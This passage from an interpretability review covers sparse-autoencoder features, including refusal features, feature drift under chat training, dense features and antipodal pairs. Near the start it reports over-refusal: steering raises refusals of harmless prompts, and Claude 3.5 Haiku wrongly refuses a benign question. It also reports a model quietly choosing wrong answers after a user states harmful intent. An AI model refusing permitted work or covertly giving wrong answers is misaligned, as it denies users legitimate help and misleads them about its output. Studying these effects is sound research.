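| Qwen3-1.7B | XSTest | 4.4% → 9.6% | 59.5% → 76.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | WildGuard | 4.3% → 18.3% | 26.3% → 40.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mixed set | 0.9% → 10.6% | 41.7% → 66.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | XSTest | 3.2% → 51.6% | 68.5% → 95.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | WildGuard | 4.4% → 30.7% | 40.5% → 54.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mixed set | 0.8% → 28.5% | 76.0% → 93.0% |

Steering increased refusals of unsafe prompts in every case, but also of safe ones. In Qwen3-4B, the increase was larger for safe prompts in all three collections, partly because the model already refused unsafe prompts often. The effect was greatest on XSTest, which tests whether models are too cautious. The chosen feature seems to promote refusal in general, largely whether or not the request is harmful. Joad and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they steered with directions from each of their 11 groups.

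These rates may overstate the effect because He et al. counted any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a refusal. Kazei's experiment shows that steering can make a model begin an answer as if refusing, without actually refusing. Such an answer would still count as a refusal if its opening contained one of the listed phrases.

### How chat training changes what a feature responds to

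Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that chat training mostly gives existing features new uses. A chat model's refusal features may therefore already exist in the base model, even though the base model is not trained to refuse. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and applied them unchanged to the chat versions.

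The SAEs transferred fairly well. Switching from web text to conversations raised the unexplained share of variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Compared with SAEs trained directly on the chat models, the loss was about 9%. The Qwen2.5 models showed almost no loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's base-model training data.

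An SAE can reconstruct the activations of both a base model and its chat version well even when different features are active in each. On 13% to 17% of tokens in ordinary text, depending on the layer, the two models' activations differed substantially. On those tokens, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. A density measured on a base model may therefore be wrong for its chat version, even with the same SAE and text.

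An SAE that transfers well on average can still fit poorly at a particular position. The SAE in Kazei's study was trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, and it explained only about half of the variance at the chat model's last prompt token. That token belongs to the chat template, which may have been rare in the SAE's training text. Refusal features are often measured at this position, so their counts may be less reliable than the average transfer suggests.

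#### The same dictionary before and after

Galichin and colleagues studied refusal at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, using the last token before the answer. They computed each feature's average activation on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only five features were among the 64 with the largest differences in both models. Most of the features that respond to harmful instructions in the chat model were thus already in the base model's dictionary but were not in its top 64. Interventions showed that these features causally influence refusal.

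The comparison has two weaknesses. The base model received its instructions without the chat template, so some of the change may come from the format. The argument is also partly circular, because an SAE trained only on the base model would have to approximate any direction created by chat training with features it already has, or leave it out. The best combination of the 64 features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the chat model's refusal direction, so part of that direction may be new.

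Some language models also refuse requests before chat training. An earlier blog post, *Base LLMs refuse too*, reports that three base models declined 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. The count was based on stock phrases, so it may have missed some refusals, especially in the base models. Chat training probably strengthens and redirects a behaviour that some base models have already learned from their training text.

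A label based on web text can therefore misdescribe a feature's role in a chat model. A feature that looked like "crime reporting" on news articles might become active on harmful requests after chat training. Its density would then depend on which model processed the text.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced both kinds of refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They started from the first word of a refusal, usually "I", and worked back through the features that contributed to it. They used the cross-layer transcoder whose ten densest features Chen and Batson later examined.

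#### From dangerous subjects to refusals

When a user asks how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These features and the word "make" activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those features, together with features for conversation between a human and an assistant, activate more general features for harmful requests and refusals, which make the response more likely to start with "I".

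A similar pattern held more widely. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, were active mostly in text resembling the pretraining data. These fed into features for many kinds of harmful requests, which were active mostly in conversations and fed into refusal features deeper in the model. Across 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features repeatedly had a strong influence.

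How often a feature is active should depend on its stage. A feature for backdoors can be active in a security manual or news report that contains no request. A feature for harmful requests should rarely be active in such text and more often in conversations. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining data, so a ranking made with such a dictionary could omit nearly all of them.

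Harmful-request features are often active on the line breaks between the user's request and the assistant's turn, so a count that excludes template tokens would miss much of their activity.

A harmful-request feature can also respond to harmless requests. When Anthropic tested one such feature on short prompts, its activation reached 79% of the highest value among its original examples on "How do I make a bomb?" and 78% when the user asked what is in *The Anarchist Cookbook*, which can be answered from an encyclopedia. Claude 3.5 Haiku also sometimes refuses by mistake. When the user spelled out "B O M B" and asked how to detect one, it declined and referred to creating explosives.

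Conversely, a refusal feature can be active when the model doesn't openly refuse. In a later set of notes, Anthropic describes a "refuse and redirect" feature that is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. The same feature was consistently active on a set of 129 two-choice questions in which the user first announced a harmful purpose. The model answered every question correctly without that announcement, but often chose the wrong answer with it, which lowered its accuracy to 48.1%. Researchers who searched for "I'm sorry" to find refusals wouldn't count these wrong answers, so the answers would raise b, the feature's measured frequency outside refusals.

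#### Unfamiliar names

Lindsey and colleagues tested how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to an unfamiliar name by asking which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model apologised and wrote that it could find no record of such a sports figure. The refusal came from a group of "can't answer" features. These receive input directly from features that are active in human–assistant conversations generally, so the model seems to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" features further.

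When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features for Jordan activate features for known people and known answers, and these inhibit the "can't answer" features, which were inactive or only weakly active on this question. A familiar name can also lead to a wrong answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, probably because his name was familiar.

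Being on by default doesn't make the "can't answer" features frequently active. They receive some input in every conversation, but they count as active only if some activation remains after inhibition. The share of turns in which they are active depends on how many questions concern people and subjects that the model doesn't recognise. Lindsey and colleagues did not measure this share.

The default also differs between models. Kazei found no feature in Qwen3-1.7B that marked wrong answers the way feature 2191 marks refusals. Kazei suggests that this model answers by default and declines only when something triggers a refusal, apparently a date after its cutoff. Llama 3.2 3B, which refused nearly all the recent-event questions it could not answer, seems closer to Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the defaults do differ this way, a question about an obscure person from the 1960s would leave the "can't answer"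 features active in Claude 3.5 Haiku, while Qwen3-1.7B would guess.

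## Do the most frequent features belong to the model or to the autoencoder?

Refusal features are frequent only within one kind of answer, whereas the features at the top of an overall ranking are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens. This is odd because SAE training favours having few features active at once. Researchers therefore suspected that these dense features were a by-product of training, and that they reduced the reconstruction error but had no meaning in the model. Alternatively, the model's activations may contain quantities that have a value at almost every token, such as position, so any accurate SAE has to represent them often. In 2025, the workshop paper *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* still called this an open question.

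Later evidence suggests that much of the signal behind dense features is in the model's activations, but that the SAE determines how many features represent it and how often each one is active.

### Removing the dense directions and training again

Sun and colleagues tested the suspicion by changing the activations and keeping the training method. If training produces dense features from any data, they should reappear when a new SAE learns from activations that lack the old dense directions. The experiment had five steps:

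1. They trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text.
2. They identified its dense features and removed the subspace spanned by those features from every activation vector.
3. They trained a second SAE on what was left.
4. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of features that were not dense, and trained a third SAE.
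5. They compared the densities in the three SAEs, and repeated the procedure with a different dictionary size (16,384 and 32,768 features).

Removing a subspace means subtracting the part of each vector that lies in it:

x′ = x − QQᵀx

The columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. If the subspace were just the first coordinate, the vector (5, 2, 1) would become (0, 2, 1).

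At both sizes, the second SAE had far fewer dense features than the original or the control. Sun and colleagues make the stronger claim in their introduction that virtually none appeared. TopK fixes the number of active features per token, so the densities in all three SAEs should add up to about the same total. Without the dense directions, the second SAE spread that activity over less frequent features.

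This rules out the simplest version of the suspicion, that training makes part of the dictionary dense whatever the input. The control also shows that removing a similar number of arbitrary features does not have the same effect, even though it probably removed more dimensions, because a hundred dense features in 50 antipodal pairs span only about 50 dimensions, while a hundred unpaired features span about 100.

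However, the control was not matched for variance. A feature active on 30% of tokens usually accounts for much more of the variation in the activations than one active on 0.3%, so the second SAE probably lost more of its input than the third. A stricter control would remove other directions with the same total variance, to test whether dense features reflect anything more specific than a few high-variance directions. Even if they don't, that would not support the idea that dense features come from SAE training alone, because high variance is also a property of the model's activations.

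The experiment also supports a claim about a subspace, not about single features. Many sets of directions span the same subspace, and the individual dense features differ between training runs even when the subspace stays the same. The same experiment could turn out differently in a middle layer, because layer 25 is one of the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B, which have more dense features than the middle ones.

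Sun and colleagues also report that the number of dense features levelled off within the first 100,000 training steps and stayed stable. This is evidence against the idea that dense features are noise that longer training would remove. It is little evidence on whether the training loss itself favours them, since features favoured by the loss would also appear early and persist.

### Antipodal pairs

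Most of the densest features have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each feature i an antipodality score:

s_i = max_(j≠i) [ sim(W_enc^(i), W_enc^(j)) · sim(W_dec^(i), W_dec^(j)) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, W_enc^(i) is the feature's encoder row and W_dec^(i) is its decoder direction. If two features have an encoder similarity of −0.95 and a decoder similarity of −0.97, the product is 0.92. A feature with an opposite decoder direction but an unrelated encoder row scores near 0, so it doesn't count as a partner. Two near-duplicates would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found that scores approached 1 only when both similarities were close to −1.

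The score rose with density, and most features with a density above 30% scored above 0.9. The pattern was the same in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the two members of a pair are never active on the same token.

A small example shows why an SAE would need two features for one quantity. Suppose the model uses a single direction to represent how formal a text is, with positive values for formal text and negative values for informal text. On five tokens, the values are −4, −1, 0, 1 and 4. Feature activations can't be negative, so one feature can cover the whole range only if the SAE's bias is at the bottom of it:

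| Value | One feature, bias at −4 | "Formal" feature, bias at 0 | "Informal" feature, bias at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Total activation | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Density | 80% | 40% | 40% |

Both solutions reconstruct every value exactly. The pair has half the total activation, so an L1 penalty favours it. A penalty on the number of active features would be the same for both, since four of the five tokens have one active feature either way.

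The pair still has an advantage in SAEs that limit the number of active features, because it can be inactive on the small values in the middle of the range. If the thresholds exclude −1 and 1, the pair is active on only two tokens, and the squared errors add up to 2. A single feature can be inactive only on values at one end of the range, so when it is active on two tokens, its squared errors add up to at least 8.7.

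A feature's density can also be far from the frequency of the underlying signal. In the example, formality is nonzero on 80% of tokens, but the ranking would list two features at 40% each, or 20% each with the higher thresholds.

### Why two features are enough

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives antipodal pairs from the training loss. The analysis assumes an ideal SAE that finds the best activations z for every token under the loss

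average of ‖Wz + b − x‖² + 2λ Σ_d z_d

with non-negative activations and decoder directions of length 1.

If x is a single number, a decoder direction can only be +1 or −1. Two features with the same direction can be merged, because adding their activations changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. Two features are therefore always enough, even if x has a small cluster of extreme values.

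Whether one feature is enough depends on how often the quantity is at its minimum. Let q be the share of tokens where the quantity is at its minimum, and suppose one feature covers all the other tokens.

1. The L1 penalty shrinks activations, so the reconstruction is too low by λ on each token where the feature is active. These tokens make up a share of 1 − q.
2. The best bias makes the errors average out to zero. On the remaining tokens, the reconstruction must therefore be too high by λ(1 − q)/q.
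3. A second feature pointing the other way could reduce that error, but the reduction outweighs the extra penalty only if the error is larger than λ.

A second feature is therefore worthwhile when (1 − q)/q is above 1, or equivalently when q is below one half. If a quantity is at its minimum on 70% of tokens, the error is only 0.43λ and the optimal code gives it one feature. At 30%, the error would be 2.3λ, so the optimal code uses an antipodal pair. The derivation assumes a small λ. Dorrell also trained ten non-negative features on a single varying number, and only two became active, with the predicted activations.

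For a very small λ, the best bias is the median of the quantity. Each feature then covers one side of the median, so neither can be active on more than half of the tokens. Dorrell presents this as matching real SAEs, whose dense features supposedly never exceed 50%. But feature 2291 in the layer-12 SAE for Gemma 2 2B has a density of 60.2% on Neuronpedia, and Sun and colleagues list it as half of an antipodal pair. The theory uses an L1 penalty, while this JumpReLU SAE was trained with a penalty on the number of active features. Such a penalty doesn't depend on the size of the activations, so the dividing line between the two features need not be at the median, and the theory explains the existence of pairs better than their exact densities.

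Dictionary size can also affect how often features are active. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions are active on a token at 3 and 4. A single feature pointing straight at that token's vector would need an activation of only 5, so it would reduce the L1 penalty from 7 to 5 with the same reconstruction. If the dictionary were large enough, the optimal SAE would have such a feature for every direction from the bias to a data point, and at most one feature would be active per token. A dense signal that occurs with many other signals would then be split among many rarer features. Real dictionaries are far too small to reach this limit, but the argument shows that density can fall as the dictionary grows, even when the model stays the same.

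Sun and colleagues also observed that, at every layer, some of the most frequent features have decoder directions that lie along the SAE's bias, b_dec. These features are harder to attribute to either the model or the SAE. The SAE adds b_dec to every reconstruction, so the features may correct it up or down when a token's vector contains more or less of the average activation than usual. They would then capture real variation in the model's activations, but describe it relative to a bias that comes from the SAE.

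### SAEs with negative activations

If non-negative activations cause the pairs, allowing negative ones should remove them. Dorrell reports that this happens with AbsoluteTopK, which keeps the k features with the largest absolute values, and credits the finding to Sun and colleagues. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes this rule because requiring non-negative activations either splits a contrast such as male versus female into two features or loses one side of it. Splitting also means that each signed quantity needs two dictionary entries instead of one, as *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out.

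In the formality example, a signed feature would have a density of 80%, the sum of the two densities it replaces. Switching to signed features would halve the number of entries for such quantities at the top of the ranking and roughly double their densities, without changing the model. Anyone who estimates the number of frequent signals in a model by counting dense features will therefore count these quantities twice unless they merge the pairs first.

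Signed features are not clearly better in other respects. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK in a small language model (Pythia-160M) and an image model (DINOv2). This contradicts earlier results for AbsTopK, possibly because the training differed.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's cross-layer transcoder has dense features, but apparently no antipodal pairs among its ten densest. Anthropic concatenated each feature's decoder directions across all the layers the feature writes to, then compared the resulting vectors. The features for content words, newlines and commas had similarities of about 0.5, so their directions partly aligned. The two features closest to opposite in meaning, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible sentence ends, had a similarity of only −0.14.

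This is compatible with the explanation for SAEs, because transcoders are trained on a different task. An SAE feature's decoder direction reconstructs what its encoder reads, so two features for opposite signs of a quantity need opposite decoder directions. A transcoder feature instead predicts what the MLP layers add in response to what its encoder reads, and those additions need not be opposites. For example, the MLP layers might promote nouns when a sentence is unlikely to end, and full stops and conjunctions when it could end. Anthropic compared the features' decoder directions, which doesn't show whether some of them read opposite signs of the same quantity.

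### The case for penalising frequent features

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published research notes that included a way to train SAEs with almost no dense features. They argued that the usual sparsity penalty puts too little pressure on frequent features. JumpReLU SAEs are typically trained with a penalty on L0, which on average equals

λ Σ_i p_i

where p_i is the density of feature i. Only the sum matters. A hundred features with a density of 1% each have the same penalty as one feature with a density of 50.5% and 99 with a density of 0.5%. If a very frequent feature reduces the reconstruction error, the penalty gives no reason to prefer several rarer ones. The same argument applies to TopK, which fixes the sum directly.

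Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the density. The resulting penalty can be written as

λ Σ_i p_i (1 + p_i/p₀)

The combined penalty is close to the ordinary one for features well below the chosen density p₀, but the squared term dominates for features well above it. They considered penalising only the square, but for a fixed average density this would minimise the variance of the densities, removing very rare features as well as very frequent ones. The combined penalty leaves the lower part of the distribution much as it was.

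They tested the method on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on instruction data. The new penalty removed most of the very frequent features and barely changed the rest of the frequency distribution. Reconstruction was slightly worse than in ordinary JumpReLU SAEs with the same L0, but compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs, an older design that computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly.

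#### Weighting interpretability by frequency

Smith and colleagues also argued for a different way to score SAEs. Researchers usually average an interpretability score over all features, or over a random sample of them, so a feature that is active on half of all tokens counts no more than one that is active on one token in 100,000. But someone who looks at the active features on a typical token will meet the frequent one far more often. The notes therefore recommend also reporting an average weighted by density:

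weighted score = Σ_i p_i I_i / Σ_i p_i

where I_i is the interpretability score of feature i. Consider an SAE with 16,384 features and an L0 of 80. Suppose 100 features have a density of 20% and a score of 0.2, and all the others score 0.8. The ordinary average is almost 0.80. The weighted average is 0.65, because the 100 poorly understood features account for a quarter of all activity.

The ordinary average can be misleading. In an extreme case, a small group of uninterpretable features could reconstruct the activations completely, while the rest of the SAE's dictionary consisted of features for specific pairs of words. The many word-pair features would give the SAE an excellent average score, even though they would explain almost nothing about the activations.

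Smith and colleagues scored each feature by how well a language model could predict its activations from an explanation. The unweighted average scores showed no clear pattern. When the scores were weighted by how often each feature was active, SAEs with the new penalty tended to score higher than those with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty, but Gated SAEs scored highest at low L0. Unlike the other types, SAEs with the new penalty also became more interpretable as L0 rose beyond a certain point. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for this.

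### Does the penalty remove noise or split real signals?

Splitting a frequent feature into rarer ones can also avoid a penalty on density. The following table shows the two penalties, without their common factor λ, for a signal present on 40% of tokens. It assumes that p₀ is 10% and that only one of the features is active at a time.

| Features for the signal | Ordinary L0 penalty | Penalty with the squared term |
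|---|---|---|
| One with a density of 40% | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Four with a density of 10% each | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Forty with a density of 1% each | 0.40 | 0.44 |

If the original feature tracked position in the sentence, the SAE could replace it with separate position features for code, dialogue, news and recipes. The model would still represent position with one direction for all four kinds of text, but the dictionary would no longer show this. Smith and colleagues themselves warned that the penalty might split one uninterpretable feature into several equally uninterpretable ones, and they suspected that Gated SAEs might do the same.

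A reader commenting on the notes made a similar objection, that frequent features might be the axes of a subspace the model uses at most tokens. They would then be hard to interpret one by one, and splitting them would make the SAE represent the model less faithfully. The reader also called the new term ad hoc. The ordinary sparsity penalty is related to finding a short description of the activations, but it is unclear why the spread of the densities should matter in itself.

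The team replied that a pathology of this kind was plausible, and that they were sharing an idea, not claiming a better method. They argued that ad hoc training methods are acceptable as long as the evaluation measures what researchers care about. The reader agreed but doubted that automated interpretability scores do this.

The weighted scores are some evidence against the simplest form of splitting. If one feature with a density of 40% and a score of 0.2 becomes four features, each with a density of 10% and the same score, the weighted average doesn't change. The average improved, which suggests that the replacements were easier to explain. But "position in recipes" may be easier to explain than "position" only because recipes are easy to recognise, so a higher score for the narrower features would not show that the model represents position separately in each kind of text.

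Three months after the notes, Sun and colleagues objected to penalties that remove dense features and argued that SAEs should instead set aside some capacity for dense subspaces. Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the notes and the paper by Sun and colleagues, so the disagreement is not between two separate groups.

A direct test would compare how well SAEs trained with and without the penalty reconstruct the dense subspace. If the penalised SAE reconstructed it equally well but used more features, the penalty would have split the signal among them. If the reconstruction were much worse, the SAE would have dropped the signal. The overall reconstruction error, which rose only slightly in the experiments, can't show which of these happened.

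### Which recent SAEs use the penalty?

In December 2025, Google DeepMind adopted a version of the penalty for Gemma Scope 2, its collection for Gemma 3. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a frequency penalty that prevented high-frequency features from forming in all models in the release, including transcoders and crosscoders as well as SAEs.

McDougall and colleagues' method differs slightly from the one in the notes. Its main penalty keeps the number of active features per token close to a target, and a second penalty applies to features with a high density. The main penalty also contains a squared term, but that term depends on the number of active features on a token, not on the density of any feature, so the main penalty would not remove dense features by itself.

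The original Gemma Scope used JumpReLU SAEs with an ordinary L0 penalty, so comparing its number of dense features with that of Gemma Scope 2 would reveal little about how Gemma 3 differs from Gemma 2. The more frequent Gemma 3 features have slightly weaker explanations, which suggests that features start becoming harder to explain at densities below 10%.

Not every recent release limits density this way. The Qwen-Scope SAE that Kazei used to study refusals fixes the number of active features per token, but one feature could still be active on half of all tokens.

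### Mixtures of rare features

Sun and colleagues do not claim that every dense feature represents a dense signal in the model. The noisy mixtures of rare features that they suspect could arise if many rare concepts have directions that overlap slightly with the decoder direction of one SAE feature. For m independent concepts, each present on a share c of tokens, a feature that is active whenever at least one of them is present has a density of

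1 − (1 − c)^m

With 100 concepts that each occur on one token in 500, the density is 18%.

The retraining experiment can't distinguish such a mixture from a real dense signal. Removing the feature's direction also removes the part of each of the 100 concepts that overlaps with it, so the mixture would not return in a new SAE either, and its absence would look like evidence for a dense signal in the model.

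Unpaired features just above the 10% threshold are probably better candidates for mixtures than features in antipodal pairs. By Dorrell's argument, a quantity at its minimum on 82% of tokens needs only one feature, so a mixture with a density of 18% should usually have no antipodal partner. Most features with a density above 30% do have one, which fits a signed quantity better than a mixture. However, two unrelated mixtures could happen to point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues describe telling mixtures from true dense features as an open challenge.

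## Would a second autoencoder give the same ranking?

SAE training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same model and text can produce a different dictionary. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* finds that individual dense features vary with the random seed, although the subspace they span is robust to it. The list of most frequent features can therefore change between runs even when both SAEs capture the same part of the model's activity.

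### One plane, two rankings

A sketch in two dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose the model represents how late a word comes in its sentence along one direction (left to right) and how formal the text is along a perpendicular one (down to up). The first run learns an antipodal pair of features for each quantity. The second run learns the same two pairs, rotated by 45 degrees. For four tokens, the activations are:

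| Run | Feature direction | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Right | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| First | Left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| First | Up | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 75% |
| First | Down | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Second | Up and right | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 100% |
| Second | Down and right | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Second | Up and left | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 50% |
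| Second | Down and left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Both runs rebuild all four vectors exactly with two active features per token, so a TopK SAE's training loss is the same for both. But the first ranking has two features tied at 75%, while the second has one that is always active and one that is never active. The labels would differ too. "Late in the sentence" fits a feature in the first run, but the top feature in the second responds to a blend of lateness and formality and might look uninterpretable.

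An L1 penalty would break the tie in favour of the first run, because its activations add up to 4 per token and the second run's add up to about 4.2.

Researchers usually match features between runs by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Delisle and Tan count a feature as shared if its best match in the other run has a similarity of at least 0.7. In the sketch, every best match is 0.71, so all the features would barely pass. But in four dimensions, two sets of perpendicular axes can be placed so that no similarity exceeds 0.5, and then no feature would have a match even though both sets span the same subspace.

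### When the most important features are the least reproducible

Delisle and Tan found that in seven of ten models, the features the model depends on most did not appear in every run. They trained TopK SAEs on a middle layer of each model, usually with five random seeds, and ranked the features by importance. To measure importance, they set one feature at a time to zero in the SAE's reconstruction, passed the result on to the later layers, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token. Because the ranking uses this ablation effect rather than density, a feature that is active on very few tokens can come first.

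For most of the models, the table gives the percentage of features with a match in another run. Pythia is a family of open models built for research.

| Model | Variance on one direction | All features | Top 50 | Top 50 after removing that direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
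| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 93.1% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

In GPT-2 small, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In the two Gemma models, important features recurred more often than others, as one would expect.

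#### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Delisle and Tan trace the problem to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream at a few token positions, often the first. Early MLP layers produce these values, which help create attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention. The values are so large that they can dominate the first principal component.

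A TopK SAE can rebuild that component in infinitely many ways. Let v be its direction, a its size on some token, and u any direction perpendicular to v. Two features with the directions

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

rebuild a·v exactly if each has an activation of a/(2 cos θ), because their components along u cancel. The choice of u and θ is free, so different seeds can lead to different features. Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. Each SAE had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of the features in use, and at most 2.6% of the tiles in any model had a match in another run.

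Cancellation also inflates the tiles' importance. At θ = 80°, removing both features produces a squared error of a², the whole signal. Removing only one produces a squared error of 8.3a², because nothing then cancels the other's component along u. In four of the affected models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lay outside the main direction. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage, so most of the measured importance did not come from losing the main direction.

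A penalty on activation size should discourage tiles, because the pair at 80° needs 5.8 times as much total activation as a single feature pointing along v. Adding such a penalty to TopK training on GPT-2 small raised the matched share of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction. However, the penalty may do more than discourage tiles, because the number of partly aligned features per SAE rose from 65 to about 1,300, though most of them now recurred across runs.

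#### Removing the direction

The proposed remedy is to remove the main direction from the activations before training and add it back to the SAE's reconstruction, so the later layers still receive it. In the affected models, this raised the matched share of the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, one can instead leave out of the ranking every feature whose squared cosine similarity with v is at least 0.01. This excluded at most 4% of the features in use and gave matched shares of 77.5–96%.

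Neither remedy makes the whole dictionary reproducible. The share of all features that matched after retraining stayed between 44% and 68%, so the remedies mainly change which features rank highest.

The dominant direction also makes an SAE look more accurate than it is. In Qwen2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction, so a ranking may omit far more than you would expect from the 99.96% figure.

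#### Does this affect density rankings?

Delisle and Tan did not rank features by density, but their counts allow a rough estimate of it. In GPT-2 small, 1.4% of tokens had unusually long activation vectors. About 63 of the 64 features active on those tokens were aligned with the main direction, compared with fewer than three on other tokens. The aligned features therefore had an average density of 5% to 6%. In Qwen2.5 7B, about 27 aligned features were active on ordinary tokens, which gives an average density of roughly 26%. Many of the irreproducible features in that model would therefore be near the top of a density ranking.

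The choice of tokens also matters. When Delisle and Tan left the first position out of the importance measurement for GPT-2 small, the matched share of the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first position reduces the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen2.5 7B the share stays at 99.7%.

The two density lists with the most evidence behind them, for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, would probably change less with a second autoencoder. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small normalise each token's vector before encoding it, which removes most of the difference in length. Gemma 2 2B is one of the models where important features recur. There seems to be no comparable measurement for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

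There is also some evidence that frequent features recur more often than rare ones. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a new kind of SAE with an ordinary one on Pythia 70M, matching features by the tokens on which they were active. Features with a close match had a median density of at least 2.5%, compared with 0.8% to 1.0% for those with almost no overlap. However, only 20 to 57 of about 4,100 features had a close match, and frequent features overlap more by chance. Two unrelated features share 18% of the tokens on which either is active if each has a density of 30%, but only 0.5% if each has a density of 1%.

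### Activation function, L0 and width

The seed's effect depends on the activation function. Delisle and Tan repeated the comparison with five types of SAE, again measuring the share of the 50 most important features that had a match in another run. This time they ranked a preselected set of features, so some figures for TopK differ from those above.

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
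|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11.0% | 100% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 10.0% | 14.0% | 12.0% | 86.0% | 98.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.0% | 33.0% | 32.0% | 47.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 97.0% |

ReLU with an L1 penalty is the most reproducible in every row and across the whole dictionary, but that is not a sufficient reason to trust its rankings more. ReLU's weak false positives raise densities, and when a penalty pushes every run towards the same solution, the runs will share the penalty's distortions as well as the model's signals.

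#### A wrong L0

L0 limits densities directly. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that it also determines whether the features are correct. They built artificial activations from known features so they could check what an SAE learned. In the smallest test, five features were each active on 40% of inputs, which gives a true L0 of 2, and the fifth tended to occur with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. Another, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training moved it away. Its directions for the first four features each took on part of the fifth. When the fifth feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those directions took on a negative part of it.

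A larger test had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 18, the SAE mixed some features but still learned many correctly. With an L0 of 5, it distorted every feature, especially the frequent ones. The densities at that setting sum to 5 rather than 11, so on average they are less than half the true frequencies.

Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the mistake. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than an SAE with the correct directions (4.88), because mixing correlated features packs more information into each active one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose a different test, based on how strongly typical activations project onto decoder directions that should be unrelated to them, and conclude from it that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. The artificial features were all perpendicular, which real ones probably aren't, so the toy results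 show that rankings of real features are at risk but not how large the risk is.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a survey of more than 600 SAEs, fits the idea that L0 affects the top of the ranking. It measured each feature's share of the total activation on an input. The ten most frequent features together had a median share of 7.8%, and in some SAEs more than 30%. Activation was generally more concentrated in SAEs with a lower L0, a trend that held for 17 of 18 combinations of width and architecture in GPT-2 small. Part of this trend is arithmetic, because a feature's share rises when fewer other features are active. If one feature has an activation of 5 and every other active feature has 1, its share is 6% when 80 features are active and 21% when 20 are.

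#### Wider dictionaries

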